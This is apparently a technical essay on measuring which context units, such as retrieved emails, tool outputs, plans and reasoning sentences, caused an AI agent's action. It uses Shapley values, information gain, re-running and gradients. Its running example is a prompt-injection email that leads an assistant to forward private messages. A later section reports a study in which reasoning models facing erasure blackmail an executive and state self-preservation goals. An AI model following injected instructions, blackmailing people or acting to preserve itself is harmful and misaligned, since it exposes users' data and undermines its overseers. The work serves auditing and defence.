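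To replace a tool output, the investigator can call the tool again with the same arguments. The result will fit the conversation. But reading an unchanged file returns the same text every time, so the file's score would be zero even if it determined everything the agent did. A repeated call can also have side effects, such as sending another message. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses mock tools for this reason and excludes real tools with side effects.

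For one of the agent's own earlier actions, the equivalent is to sample the action again. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) discusses this option for reinforcement learning. Sampling from the agent's own policy tests whether the specific action mattered compared with what the agent typically does. Sampling from a reference policy measures the action's improvement over that policy, and sampling uniformly at random measures its contribution relative to random behavior.

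The possible contents also need probabilities, which matter most for rare attacks. *Quantifying causal influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2012) contrasts mutual information with channel capacity, the highest mutual information that any set of probabilities could produce. For the email example, the capacity is 0.50 bits, reached when about 45% of emails contain the instruction. If only one email in a thousand contains it, the expected gain is just 0.0034 bits, but the capacity is still 0.50 bits. The user's line about checking before acting has a capacity of 0.16 bits, so capacity ranks the email higher, as an investigator worried about attacks would want. Janzing and colleagues prefer mutual information because capacity can depend on inputs that rarely or never occur. For a security audit, that may be an advantage if someone has included the attack among the possible contents.

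### Units that overlap

Suppose the assistant retrieves two documents that both contain an instruction to forward messages. The probability of forwarding is 0.02 if neither document has the instruction and 0.75 if either or both do. In a second case, one document tells the agent to forward messages to the audit address and the other says what that address is. The probability is then 0.75 with both documents and 0.02 otherwise. The log-probability gains for forwarding, in bits, depend on how the investigator scores the documents:

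| Method | Same instruction in both | Instruction and address |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 and 0 | 5.23 and 5.23 |
| Each document alone | 5.23 and 5.23 | 0 and 0 |
| Added in order | 5.23 and 0 | 0 and 5.23 |
| Shapley value | 2.61 and 2.61 | 2.61 and 2.61 |

In the first case, leave-one-out attributes the action to neither document, because when either is removed, the other makes up for it. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) found that leave-one-out scored duplicated supporting sentences as irrelevant, to the point that its selection of sentences became close to random. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gave every agent in a team an identical clone, and leave-one-out failed in the same way.

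Real duplicates may have some effect, unlike the second copy in the example. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) describes one earlier study in which an exact copy of a retrieved item left overall accuracy unchanged, and another in which paraphrased repetition changed a model's belief more readily than the same number of diverse documents. If the second document raised the probability of forwarding from 0.75 to 0.9, leave-one-out would give each document 0.26 bits, which is still far too low.

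The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff, averages a unit's contribution over every order in which the units could be added. If v(S) is the log-probability of forwarding when only the units in S have their actual content, and there are n units in total, unit i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that exclude i. With two documents there are two orders. Each document contributes 5.23 bits in one order and nothing in the other, so it receives 2.61. The shares always add up to the total effect, unlike the leave-one-out scores in the second case, which add up to twice the total. Shah tested this in a simulation where a failure required two steps to go wrong together. Shapley estimates attributed 0.44 and 0.45 of the probability of failure to those steps and almost none to a third, while scores for single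 steps added up to more than the total.

However, the equal shares hide the difference between the two cases. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that two identical models each receive half the credit even though either one is redundant. The difference matters to an investigator because preventing the forwarding requires removing both documents in the first case but only one in the second. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) detects this kind of difference with interaction information, which is positive for redundant sources and negative for complementary ones. For a single action, the equivalent is the sum of the documents' separate gains minus their joint gain. This is +5.23 bits for the repeated instruction and −5.23 bits for the instruction and address.

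Copying a unit also affects its Shapley value. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) shows that duplicating an input can increase its combined share when each addition is worth less the more is already there. If an attacker wrote one of the two documents containing the same instruction and adds another copy, each of the three units receives 1.74 bits and the attacker's total rises from 2.61 to 3.49 bits. In an audit, the drop in each copy's score is the greater concern, because with 50 copies each would score only 0.1 bits and a list of high-scoring units might omit them all. Grouping near-identical passages into one unit prevents this. The Banzhaf value, which gives every subset equal weight, would keep the total for the attacker's two copies at 2.61 bits, but its scores do not generally add up to the total effect.

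Shapley values can also divide a realized gain, which did not add up over units in the previous section. Watson, O'Hara and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values*, worked this out for ordinary prediction models. Their KL version weights every step by the probabilities under the full context:

contribution = Σ p(a | all units) log₂ [p(a | S and i) / p(a | S)]

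The Shapley values then add up to the realized gain of the whole context. If the only possible actions are forwarding and not forwarding, the total for the two documents is 3.43 bits, or 1.71 each. However, contributions can be negative. If the agent reads the instructing email and then the security notice, the email contributes −1.47 bits and the notice +1.47, because the email moved the agent away from its final action distribution. The contributions still add up exactly, but an investigator looking only for large positive scores would miss the attack.

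Averaging over every order is not always appropriate. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) keeps only the orders that agree with known causal relationships. If the second document is the agent's own summary of the first, the original comes first and receives all 5.23 bits. Qian and colleagues' scores are related because they follow the order of the agent's history. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) suggests that asymmetric values may be preferable when the temporal order is clear, but warns that adding a causal link of zero strength can change them. Two documents returned by the same search have no meaningful order, so there is no reason to give all the credit to the one the software listed first.

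Exact Shapley values require a score for every subset of units, so 20 units require scoring more than a million contexts. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) therefore describes them as feasible only for a small number of documents. It also states that its calculation assumes the documents are independent, although documents retrieved for the same query often overlap.

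Complementary units cause a further problem for expected gain. Suppose an agent pays an invoice only if its number matches a purchase record, and each number is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the two numbers vary independently, the agent pays half the time whatever the invoice number is, so the invoice alone has an expected gain of zero. With the record held fixed, the invoice's expected gain is 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues use a similar example to show why replacements for several inputs must be independent. If the numbers in the logs always match and the investigator replaces both with another matching pair, the agent still pays, and the investigator would conclude that neither document matters.

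### Interventions and evidence from logs

Replacing an input is a causal intervention if the investigator chooses the new content independently of everything else that affects the action, keeps the other inputs fixed and runs the model again. This is unusually easy to arrange for a single action. All the text that reaches the model is in the prompt, so nothing else has to change along with the email. Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, define a version of mutual information for such cases:

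I(X → A) = Σ p(x) Σ p(a | do(x)) log₂ [p(a | do(x)) / Σ p(x′) p(a | do(x′))]

Here do(x) means setting X to x rather than observing it. When the rest of the context is fixed and p(x) is the replacement distribution, this is the expected information gain of a context unit.

Mutual information computed from logs can differ greatly from the score obtained by adding or removing a context unit by hand. Suppose half of a company's assistants have a permissive system prompt and forward 40% of messages, while the others forward 2%. An email footer appears in 90% of the messages that the permissive assistants receive and 10% of the messages that the others receive, but it has no effect on any of them. In the logs, the assistants forward 36% of messages with the footer and 6% of messages without it, which gives a mutual information of 0.11 bits. The system prompt is a confounder because it affects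 forwarding and is associated with the footer. Adding or removing the footer by hand would give the correct score of zero.

Controlling for other inputs does not always solve the problem. In one of Ay and Polani's examples, X and Y are both copies of the same coin flip, and Z copies X. Once Y is known, X adds no information about Z, so the conditional mutual information is zero even though X determines Z completely. The information flow from X to Z, with Y set by intervention, is 1 bit. They then change the mechanism so that Z copies X if X and Y agree and is random if they differ. The flow falls to 0.31 bits, but the observed data look the same because X and Y never differ in them. An agent's stored memory that always repeats the user's instruction would create the same difficulty. The investigator could not tell from any number of ordinary logs which of the two the agent follows, and would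 have to give them different contents and run the model.

Janzing and colleagues prove how much conditional mutual information misses. They measure the causal strength of an input X by cutting its link to the output Y and feeding Y with random draws of X that are independent of the other inputs Z:

causal strength = I(X; Y | Z) + D(p(Y | Z) ‖ p_cut(Y | Z))

The second term is zero if X and Z are independent, and the first is zero if X is an exact copy of Z. Their measure is also an average of realized gains over the contexts in the logs, with each baseline computed from the random draws. *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) applies the idea to one state at a time, scoring an agent's influence on its surroundings as an average KL divergence over the actions available in that state.

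Logs alone are enough if the contents were assigned at random, for example because an operator was testing two system prompts. Otherwise, an investigator can use the logs to find alternative contents and estimate how common each one is, but should get the action probabilities by running the model.

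## Measuring influence that passes through the agent's own later steps

When an action immediately follows a context unit, changing the unit and running the model gives a clear measure of its influence. In a longer run, the agent may read a document at step 3, write a plan at step 5 and take the action under investigation at step 12. Most of the document's influence on the action may pass through the plan, so the document's score depends on whether the investigator keeps the recorded plan or lets the agent write a new one.

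### Fixed-history replay and re-running

Fixed-history replay keeps the plan:

1. Take the exact prompt that the model received at step 12.
2. Replace the document with an alternative, leaving all the later text as it was.
3. Compute the model's action probabilities at step 12.
4. Repeat for the other alternatives and compare the average with the probabilities under the actual document.

Re-running lets the agent write a new plan:

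1. Return the agent and its environment to step 3, just before the document arrived.
2. Supply either the actual document or an alternative.
3. Let the agent generate every later step afresh, with the tools responding to whatever it now does.
4. Repeat many times for each document, and count how often the agent takes the action.
5. Compare the frequency under the actual document with the average over the replacement distribution.

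Fixed-history replay shows whether the document still affected the action, given everything the agent had written and seen since reading it. To find out whether the agent would have been as likely to take the action if it had read something else, an investigator can re-run the agent. Explaining why an assistant forwarded a private message usually requires re-running it.

Suppose one document in ten tells the agent to forward messages. The probabilities below are again invented.

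| Document | Probability | Plan includes forwarding | Agent forwards, with that plan | Agent forwards, with another plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructing | 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| Ordinary | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.02 |

In the recorded run, the document contained the instruction, the plan included forwarding and the agent forwarded the message. Fixed-history replay keeps that plan, so the probability of forwarding is 0.90 with the actual document and 0.855 on average. The document's log-probability gain is only 0.07 bits. Re-running gives

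0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.04 = 0.728

for the instructing document and 0.0615 for an ordinary one, with an average of 0.128. The gain is now 2.51 bits. The realized gains differ even more, at 0.013 and 1.37 bits. If the investigator then resamples the plan with the instructing document in place, the plan's own gain is 0.31 bits. It is small because the document had already made such a plan likely.

*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) defines a step's direct effect as its effect when the later steps are held fixed as recorded, and its total effect as its effect when the agent decides those steps again. The mediated effect is the total effect minus the direct effect, which in the example is 2.43 of the 2.51 bits. Reporting the mediated effect as a percentage of the total can mislead, because the direct and mediated effects can have opposite signs, in which case the percentage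 may exceed 100%.

Mahale also recommends reporting how plausible the pinned steps are. After an ordinary document, the agent would write a forwarding plan only 5% of the time, so fixed-history replay pairs the document with a plan that would rarely follow it. If compaction has removed the document from the prompt by step 12, there is nothing left to replace, so the document's direct effect at that step is zero, however much it shaped the plan.

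### Influence that outlasts its source

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) tested a similar case with multiple-choice questions. They gave a reasoning model a hint that favored a wrong answer, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is B. For each of 40 questions on which the hint worked, they chose one chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before answering) that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the question, added the opening sentences of this reasoning, and had the model continue 100 times. The more sentences they included, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually without a sudden jump at any one sentence. An investigator who deleted the hint but kept the reasoning could easily miss the hint's influence.

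Influence can also pass between agents. Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, had chains of three language models judge whether voters should recall Taiwanese officials. Ten partisan social media comments shifted the first model's position by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to 1. All three models had the same official evidence, but only the first saw the comments. Each later model saw its predecessor's position, confidence and reasons. The third model's position still shifted by 0.078. Most of the influence passed through the written reasons. When the researchers left them out, the average drift in the second and third models fell from 0.097 to 0.021.

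Only 4.9% of the first model's reasons restated a claim from the comments, so reading the transcripts would rarely have revealed the connection. Models repeated their predecessor's position 76% of the time when the predecessor was the same model and 53% when it was a different one, so an agent that reads its own plan may retain more of the influence than these chains did.

Plans can in turn strongly affect actions. In *The Default Trap*, Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave customer-service agents plans that prioritized one of two records. For one model on retail tasks, switching the priority changed the probability of reading a given record by 90.6 percentage points. Deleting the plan changed it by only 6.0 points because the agent usually chose that record anyway. Measuring the plan's influence by deleting it would therefore miss most of that influence.

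In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) looked for mediated influence in a search agent that answered questions using Wikipedia. One question asked for the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor. The first useful passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but not her party. It did not help a model that saw only that passage and the question, but the agent needed the name for its next search.

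For 1,000 questions, the researchers deleted the documents the agent had read, one at a time, and re-ran the rest of the search after each deletion. They combined the resulting changes in the final answer, the quality of the next query and the number of turns into one score. Across 23,322 observations, this score had almost no correlation (−0.026) with how much the document helped a model that read it in isolation. About 36% of the documents were useful to the agent but not in isolation.

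That percentage is less informative than it looks. Only 3.3% of documents helped in isolation, so a figure of about 36% would be expected if the two measures were unrelated. Deleting a document also slightly improved the final answer on average. Since the comparison used single runs, some of these documents may only have changed the agent's path without providing anything it needed. The near-zero correlation is still a good reason not to use a document's value in isolation as a substitute for re-running the agent.

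### What to compare a re-run with

A re-run can differ from the record even if the investigator changes nothing, because the agent samples all its later steps again. Comparing re-runs with the recorded outcome can therefore make an irrelevant step look important. Shah identified this problem, and Mahale illustrates it with a chain of four steps. The second step is a retrieval that returns 0 or 1, and the fourth is an action that copies the retrieval 90% of the time. The outcome is the average of the retrieval and action values. The first and third steps have no effect. In a run where the outcome was 1, resampling the first step and everything after it lowers the expected outcome by 0.50, the same amount as resampling the retrieval.

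Re-running the actual content as well solves this. The expected outcome is then 0.5 whatever the first step contains, so that step scores zero. The retrieval still makes a difference of 0.45, because the expected outcome is 0.95 with the recorded retrieval and 0.5 on average.

Shah instead selects the latest step whose effect is clearly different from zero. On Mahale's chain, this rule selected the action in all 60 simulated runs. Mahale's own method, which reuses the recorded random draws for later steps, assigned the largest effect to the retrieval in 52 of them. Shah's rule finds the point after which the outcome was settled, whereas Mahale's method is meant to find the step that made the difference. Reusing the random draws can hide real influence. In about one run in ten, the retrieval's direct and mediated effects cancelled exactly, so its total effect was zero.

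Comparing two runs is also difficult because their steps soon stop corresponding. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed a web agent's chosen action from the list of options and re-ran the agent. At the next step, the agent chose the same action as in the original run only 28% of the time. After a change at step 3, the new run may have no equivalent of the original step 12, so the investigator needs an outcome that applies to the whole run, such as whether the agent forwards the private message at any point.

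Some designs hold part of the later history fixed. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) changes one of a model's replies in a conversation and then replays the original user messages. This keeps the conversations comparable, but it excludes any influence the changed reply would have had by leading the user to respond differently.

### Resampling reasoning sentences

Re-running is easiest with an agent's own reasoning, since producing new text doesn't require an environment. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They took one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, with an average of 144 sentences. For each sentence, they generated 100 rollouts (complete continuations) that kept it and 100 in which the model wrote another sentence in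 its place and continued from there. A sentence's importance is

D(p(answer | different sentence) ‖ p(answer | original sentence))

The model often wrote almost the same sentence again, which is little evidence of whether the original mattered. Bogdan and colleagues therefore counted only rollouts in which the new sentence had a different meaning. A sentence qualified if the cosine similarity between its embedding (a numerical representation of its meaning) and the original's was below 0.8, the median. The scores become unreliable when fewer than about ten rollouts pass this test.

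This measure resembles realized information gain but differs in two ways. The baseline distribution comes first in the KL divergence instead of second, and the filter excludes alternatives that resemble the original. The scores therefore do not average to mutual information.

Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those in which the model backtracked, were generally more important than calculations. The results were similar for a second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It was heading for the wrong answer, 20, until it proposed converting the number to decimal first in its thirteenth sentence. This sharply raised its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19. An older method that stops the model at each sentence and forces an immediate answer missed the importance of this sentence,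 because the model had not yet done the calculation. Across all the solutions, that method ranked calculations highest.

Bogdan and colleagues also measured direct effects by preventing the model from attending to one sentence while leaving the later text unchanged, as in fixed-history replay. The results correlated positively with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 solutions, but the average correlation was only 0.20. Sampling noise probably explains some of the disagreement, but direct effects are still a poor substitute for total effects.

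### Stated reasons for blackmail

Removing a sentence once may not remove the idea, because the model can express it again later. Macar and colleagues studied this in a scenario where an AI email assistant learns that its company will erase it and that the executive responsible is having an affair. They collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. They measured a sentence's resilience by how many times they had to resample before its content stopped reappearing. They also calculated a stricter importance score using only rollouts in which nothing similar to the removed sentence appeared in the later reasoning.

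Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival," disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other type of sentence. They scored only about 0.001–0.003 on the stricter importance measure, which suggests that they did little to cause the blackmail. Sentences that formed a plan scored higher. The original importance score was roughly the same for all types of sentence.

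The result for plans is partly a product of the method. A model that blackmails someone will usually have mentioned the plan in its reasoning, so selecting rollouts without that mention tends to select those without blackmail. The selection therefore depends on what the model did later, and is no longer a pure intervention. If self-preservation were closely tied to blackmail, the same bias should raise its scores too, so its low scores are more convincing than the result for plans.

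Macar and colleagues caution that their null result does not settle whether self-preservation plays a role inside the models. The email about the erasure also stayed in the prompt throughout, so it could have influenced the decision even when the model did not write about survival. Measuring that influence would require replacing the email and re-running the agent.

### Expected success instead of KL divergence

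Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, object that, besides not showing direction, KL divergence can be inflated by changes in the probabilities of irrelevant answers. Suppose the email assistant's probabilities of summarizing, forwarding and asking are (0.49, 0.02, 0.49). One sentence changes them to (0.90, 0.02, 0.08) and another to (0.45, 0.10, 0.45). The first change has a realized gain of 0.58 bits and the second 0.12 bits, but only the second makes forwarding more likely.

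Their alternative is a step's advantage, a quantity from reinforcement learning:

advantage = P(success | reasoning so far and this step) − P(success | reasoning so far)

Success can mean reaching the correct answer or, if the goal is to explain what the model did, reaching the same answer as in the original run. If forwarding counts as success, the two sentences above have advantages of 0 and 0.08.

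Du and colleagues estimated advantage with 50 rollouts per step, mainly for small Qwen3 models on mathematics problems. They called a step consequential if they were at least 95% confident that it changed the probability of success by more than 0.1. With extended thinking turned off, only about 2% of the smallest model's steps qualified. In one solution, two similar sentences expressed doubt about an earlier step, but only one had an effect, raising the probability of the final answer from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions were poor at identifying consequential steps, which is further evidence that an investigator cannot rely on reading a log.

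Advantage ignores irrelevant answers, but it is near zero for a calculation that the model would almost always perform, even if the answer depends on that calculation. The similarity filter in *Thought Anchors* is meant for such cases, but it leaves few usable rollouts in them. Advantage also understates influence on rare actions. A document that raises the probability of a data leak from 0.1% to 2% has an advantage of only 0.019, well below the threshold of 0.1, but a log-probability gain of 4.3 bits. Log-probability gain also ignores irrelevant answers, so it is the better choice for rare harms.

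Another experiment shows why an investigator should score the prompt as well as the reasoning. Du and colleagues asked a model to judge moral dilemmas, with or without a cue suggesting the answer. Without the cue, 58% of responses contained a consequential step, compared with 15% with it. The cue had often determined the answer before the reasoning began. This is compatible with the gradual effect of hints in *Thought Branches*, because those researchers removed the hint and measured only the influence that passed through the reasoning.

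### Tool outputs and environments that cannot be reset

Re-running from a tool output requires restoring everything the agent could affect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested how reliably this works in a simulated environment whose tools sometimes failed at random, with a fixed program in place of the model. They restored 24 saved states that matched the originals exactly, but the restored runs diverged from the live run in 9 cases when tools failed 5% of the time and in 20 cases when they failed 20% of the time. The runs diverged because the snapshots had not recorded the position of the random number generator, and saving it eliminated the differences. Runs restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, so comparing them would not have exposed the fault. None of the differences changed the final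 grade, but nobody has measured how much such errors alter a real agent's behavior.

Some environments are easier to restore than others. *TrajEvolve* (2026) lists code generation and debugging as suitable because programs can run again on the same inputs. It also lists web search, although a live search engine may return different results a week later. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) avoids repeating the early steps by returning recorded results up to the point of the change and running live only after it. The investigator must still be able to reset, isolate or restore external state. A sent email and its effect on the recipient cannot be undone, so re-running would need a simulated inbox and perhaps a simulated recipient.

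Comparing re-runs that use the actual content with re-runs that use alternatives also works for tool outputs, but here too the original content can reappear. If the investigator changes only what the agent read from a file at step 3, the agent may open the same file at step 6 and find the original text. Changing the file itself is safer because later reads will then be consistent with the first.

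Generating alternatives by having the model resample its own sentences does not work for tool outputs, because the model does not write them. The investigator needs a separate distribution of replacements. In the blackmail experiments, sentences that the model had generated in context changed its decisions far more than handwritten ones, and an implausible replacement for a tool output could distort the result in much the same way as a handwritten sentence. The similarity filter is also unsuitable, because two tool outputs that differ only in an email address have nearly the same embedding but can lead to opposite outcomes. There is also little reason to expect the ranking of plans above calculations to indicate which tool outputs matter.

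When a full reset is impossible, or when thousands of rollouts would cost too much, an investigator can sometimes measure the path in pieces. If the agent used no tools between reading the document and writing the plan, regenerating the plan requires only the model. Fixed-history replay can then supply the probability of forwarding for each combination of document and plan. For an ordinary document in the earlier example, this gives

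0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.0615

which is the same as the result of re-running. The shortcut works only if the tool outputs between steps 5 and 12 would have been the same under either plan. If the plan determined which files the agent opened, the investigator has to let the agent open them.

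## How the scores depend on the way actions and inputs are described

In the email example, the agent could summarize, forward or ask. But a real log contains tool calls and sentences, and the investigator has to decide which of them count as the same action. Some changes to the description leave the scores unchanged, while others can reverse a ranking.

### Relabeling

Reparameterization means describing the same actions or inputs in different coordinates or labels without losing information. For a list of separate actions, it is simply a one-to-one relabeling. If each action a gets its own new label b, then b has the probability that a had, both with the unit's actual content in place and in the baseline. The KL divergence

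Σ p(a | x) log₂ [p(a | x) / p(a)]

therefore has the same terms as before, perhaps in a different order. The same argument applies to mutual information, whether the investigator relabels the actions, the contents or both.

Relabeling a list of actions also leaves its entropy unchanged, but the entropy of a continuous quantity depends on its units. If an agent pays an invoice whose amount is equally likely to be anywhere between $10 and $20, the density is 1/10 per dollar and the entropy is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. In cents, the density is 1/1,000 and the entropy is 9.97 bits. In thousands of dollars, the entropy is −6.64 bits. KL divergence stays the same because a change of units multiplies both of the densities being compared by the same factor, which cancels in their ratio.

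A change of units also cancels when one entropy is subtracted from another, but a nonlinear change generally doesn't. Let half of all invoices lead to a payment between $10 and $20 and the other half to one between $100 and $200, with every amount in each range equally likely. The scores in bits are:

| Invoice | Entropy reduction, amount in dollars | Entropy reduction, logarithm of the amount | KL divergence, either way |
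|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.66 | 1 | 1 |
| Large | −0.66 | 1 | 1 |

This matters only if the investigator treats a number as continuous. An agent writes its payment as text, and there are finitely many texts of a given length.

### Coarsening

Merging several actions into one category can lose information. The rule that split an action's gain between the tool and its arguments applies to categories too:

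gain for actions = gain for categories + Σ p(category | x) × gain within that category

No term on the right can be negative, so coarsening never increases the realized gain. The gain stays the same if the content does not change the relative probabilities of the merged actions. Averaging over contents shows that the same is true of expected gain.

How much information is lost depends on which actions are merged. The table gives realized gains in bits for the instructing email and for the user's line about checking before acting. That line raised the probability of asking from 0.08 to 0.48 and left the probability of forwarding at 0.02.

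| Categories | Instructing email | Line about checking |
|---|---|---|
| Summarize, forward, ask | 1.82 | 0.13 |
| Forward, anything else | 1.79 | 0 |
| Summarize, anything else | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| Ask, anything else | 0.008 | 0.13 |

An investigator who is interested only in forwarding loses almost nothing by merging the other two actions. But merging summarizing with forwarding hides the attack, because the email mostly moves probability between those two actions. The line about checking then scores about 15 times as high as the email.

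Entropy reduction for a single content has no such guarantee. Counting summarizing and forwarding as one action raises the email's entropy reduction from −0.165 to +0.105 bits, because the agent almost never asks once it has read the email.

### Categories for an agent's actions

Without merging, differences in wording count as differences in action. Suppose the assistant writes 5% of its summaries in French on average, but 95% after reading a French email. If it summarizes 90% of the time in either case, the French email has a realized gain of 3.44 bits over the exact texts. That is nearly twice the gain of the instructing email, even though the French email changed only the language of the summaries.

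With tool calls, the opposite risk is describing the action too coarsely. If an agent forwards a weekly report every time and the investigator records only the name of the tool, an earlier email's gain is zero. But if the agent sends the report to a stranger 1% of the time on average and 90% of the time after that email, the gain is 5.5 bits when the recipient is recorded as part of the action. Sensible categories would distinguish internal from external recipients but ignore the wording of the covering note.

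Tokens are a poor basis for categories because the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. Nguyen and colleagues avoid this by defining answers as a set of strings in which none is the beginning of another and every possible output begins with one of them. The strings' probabilities then add up to 1 and do not depend on where the token boundaries fall. For a tool call, the strings could run to the end of the recipient's address. In their experiments, however, they used only the next token. This is a coarsening, because the whole action determines its first token. A KL score for the first token can therefore understate the gain for the full action but not overstate it.

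They suggest grouping open-ended outputs by meaning. This would deal with the French summaries, but it could merge two calls that differ only in an email address. An investigator can use rules for the consequential arguments and group only the remaining text by meaning.

The investigator should fix the categories before seeing the scores. Even with only three actions, the choice of categories determines whether the email or the line about checking ranks first, so someone who favors one explanation could choose categories that support it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) makes a similar case for reporting every choice behind an attribution score. The survey lists five such choices, including the baseline and how inputs are perturbed. It omits the choice of action categories because it treats a model's output as a single number, but an investigator studying an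 agent should report that choice too.

### Sampling temperature

Temperature changes the action probabilities themselves. At temperature T, the probability of a choice becomes

p_T(a) = p(a)^(1/T) / Σ p(b)^(1/T)

where the sum runs over all available choices b. Software applies this formula to each token in turn, which is generally not the same as applying it to whole actions. If the email assistant chooses among its three actions with a single token, the scores in bits are:

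| Temperature | Instructing email, realized gain | Email channel, expected gain | Line about checking, realized gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 2.83 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 0 | 3.32 | 0.47 | 0 |

At temperature zero, the agent is deterministic, and a content's realized gain is log₂(1/s), where s is the total probability of the contents that lead to the same action. The score therefore measures how unusual the action is. Only instructing emails, a tenth of the total, lead to forwarding, so they score log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. The line about checking scores zero because summarizing is still the most likely action, even though the line makes asking almost as likely.

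The averaged baseline keeps these scores finite because it includes the actual content with probability p(x). The actual content can therefore make an action at most 1/p(x) times as likely as it is under the baseline, so the gain cannot exceed log₂[1/p(x)]. With deletion as the baseline, a deterministic agent's scores would all be either zero or infinite. To explain a recorded run, the investigator should use the agent's actual settings. Repeating the calculation at temperature 1 can reveal units that came close to changing the action.

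The context can have an effect similar to that of the temperature setting. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, treat the length of a model's final hidden state, the vector from which it computes the next-token probabilities, as an inverse temperature β. If the direction of that vector stays fixed, entropy H falls as β rises:

dH/dβ = −β V(β)

Here V(β) is the variance of the normalized token scores under the model's probabilities. The Temperature Scope method ranks tokens by how sensitive β is to each one. Like entropy reduction, it has the weakness that a token can rank highly for making the model more confident, regardless of which action the model favors.

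### Gradients and coordinates

Gradients are derivatives with respect to the coordinates in which the model represents text, whereas replacing one email with another does not involve those coordinates.

The problem appears even in a model with two embedding coordinates. Suppose the score for forwarding has derivatives (3, 0) with respect to one token's embedding and (0, 4) with respect to another's. The second token ranks first because its gradient is longer. If we double the second coordinate of every embedding and have the next layer halve it, the model gives the same output for every text. But the second token's derivatives are now (0, 2), so the first token ranks higher.

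Multiplying each derivative by the coordinate's value, a method called gradient × input, removes this dependence because the doubling and the halving cancel. The result is still sensitive to shifts in the input values. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 to 1. They then built a second network for values from −1 to 0 and adjusted its biases so that both gave identical outputs. Raw gradients produced the same heatmaps for the two networks, but gradient × input did not. When they used a checkered pattern as the shift, they could make that pattern appear in the explanation for a digit.

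Integrated gradients average the derivatives along a straight line from a baseline to the input, then multiply by the difference between the input and the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced the method, required that two networks computing the same function receive the same scores. This requirement doesn't cover a change of input coordinates, because the two networks then take different numbers as input. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) describes a further property that applies here. The scores stay the same if someone shifts and stretches both the input and the baseline and adjusts the model to match. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) that, among methods that follow one path without reversing any coordinate, only integrated gradients has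 this property and also treats interchangeable inputs equally.

The baseline has to shift with the input. When Kindermans and colleagues used a black image as the baseline, the scores stayed the same after the pixel range changed, because black became −1 in the second network. The scores did change with a baseline of zeros, because it stayed at zero. A zero embedding, a common baseline for text, has the same weakness.

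Nonlinear changes to how inputs are described alter integrated gradients even when the baseline is converted to match. For a model that outputs x × y, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 1), each input receives a score of ½. Describing the first input by its square, u = x², turns the model into √u × y. The baseline and the input are still (0, 0) and (1, 1), but the first input now receives ⅓ and the second ⅔. The scores change because integrated gradients follows a straight line from the baseline to the input, and a straight line in the new coordinates is a curve in the old ones.

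| Score | Shift | Rescaling one coordinate | Nonlinear change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Gradient × input | Changes | Same | Changes |
| Integrated gradients, baseline moved with the input | Same | Same | Changes |
| KL divergence between action distributions | Same | Same | Same |

Such choices help explain why attribution methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

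### Fisher information

For small changes, derivatives can be combined into a quantity that approximates KL divergence. Let θ be the embedding of a context unit and d a small change to it. The divergence between the action distributions before and after the change is

D = Σ p(a | θ) [log p(a | θ) − log p(a | θ + d)]

*Natural Gradient Methods* (2023) gives the derivation. The first step is to expand the last logarithm in powers of d. The first-order term contains the sum of the derivatives of all the action probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The second-order term remains:

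D ≈ ½ d′Fd, with F = Σ p(a | θ) g(a) g(a)′

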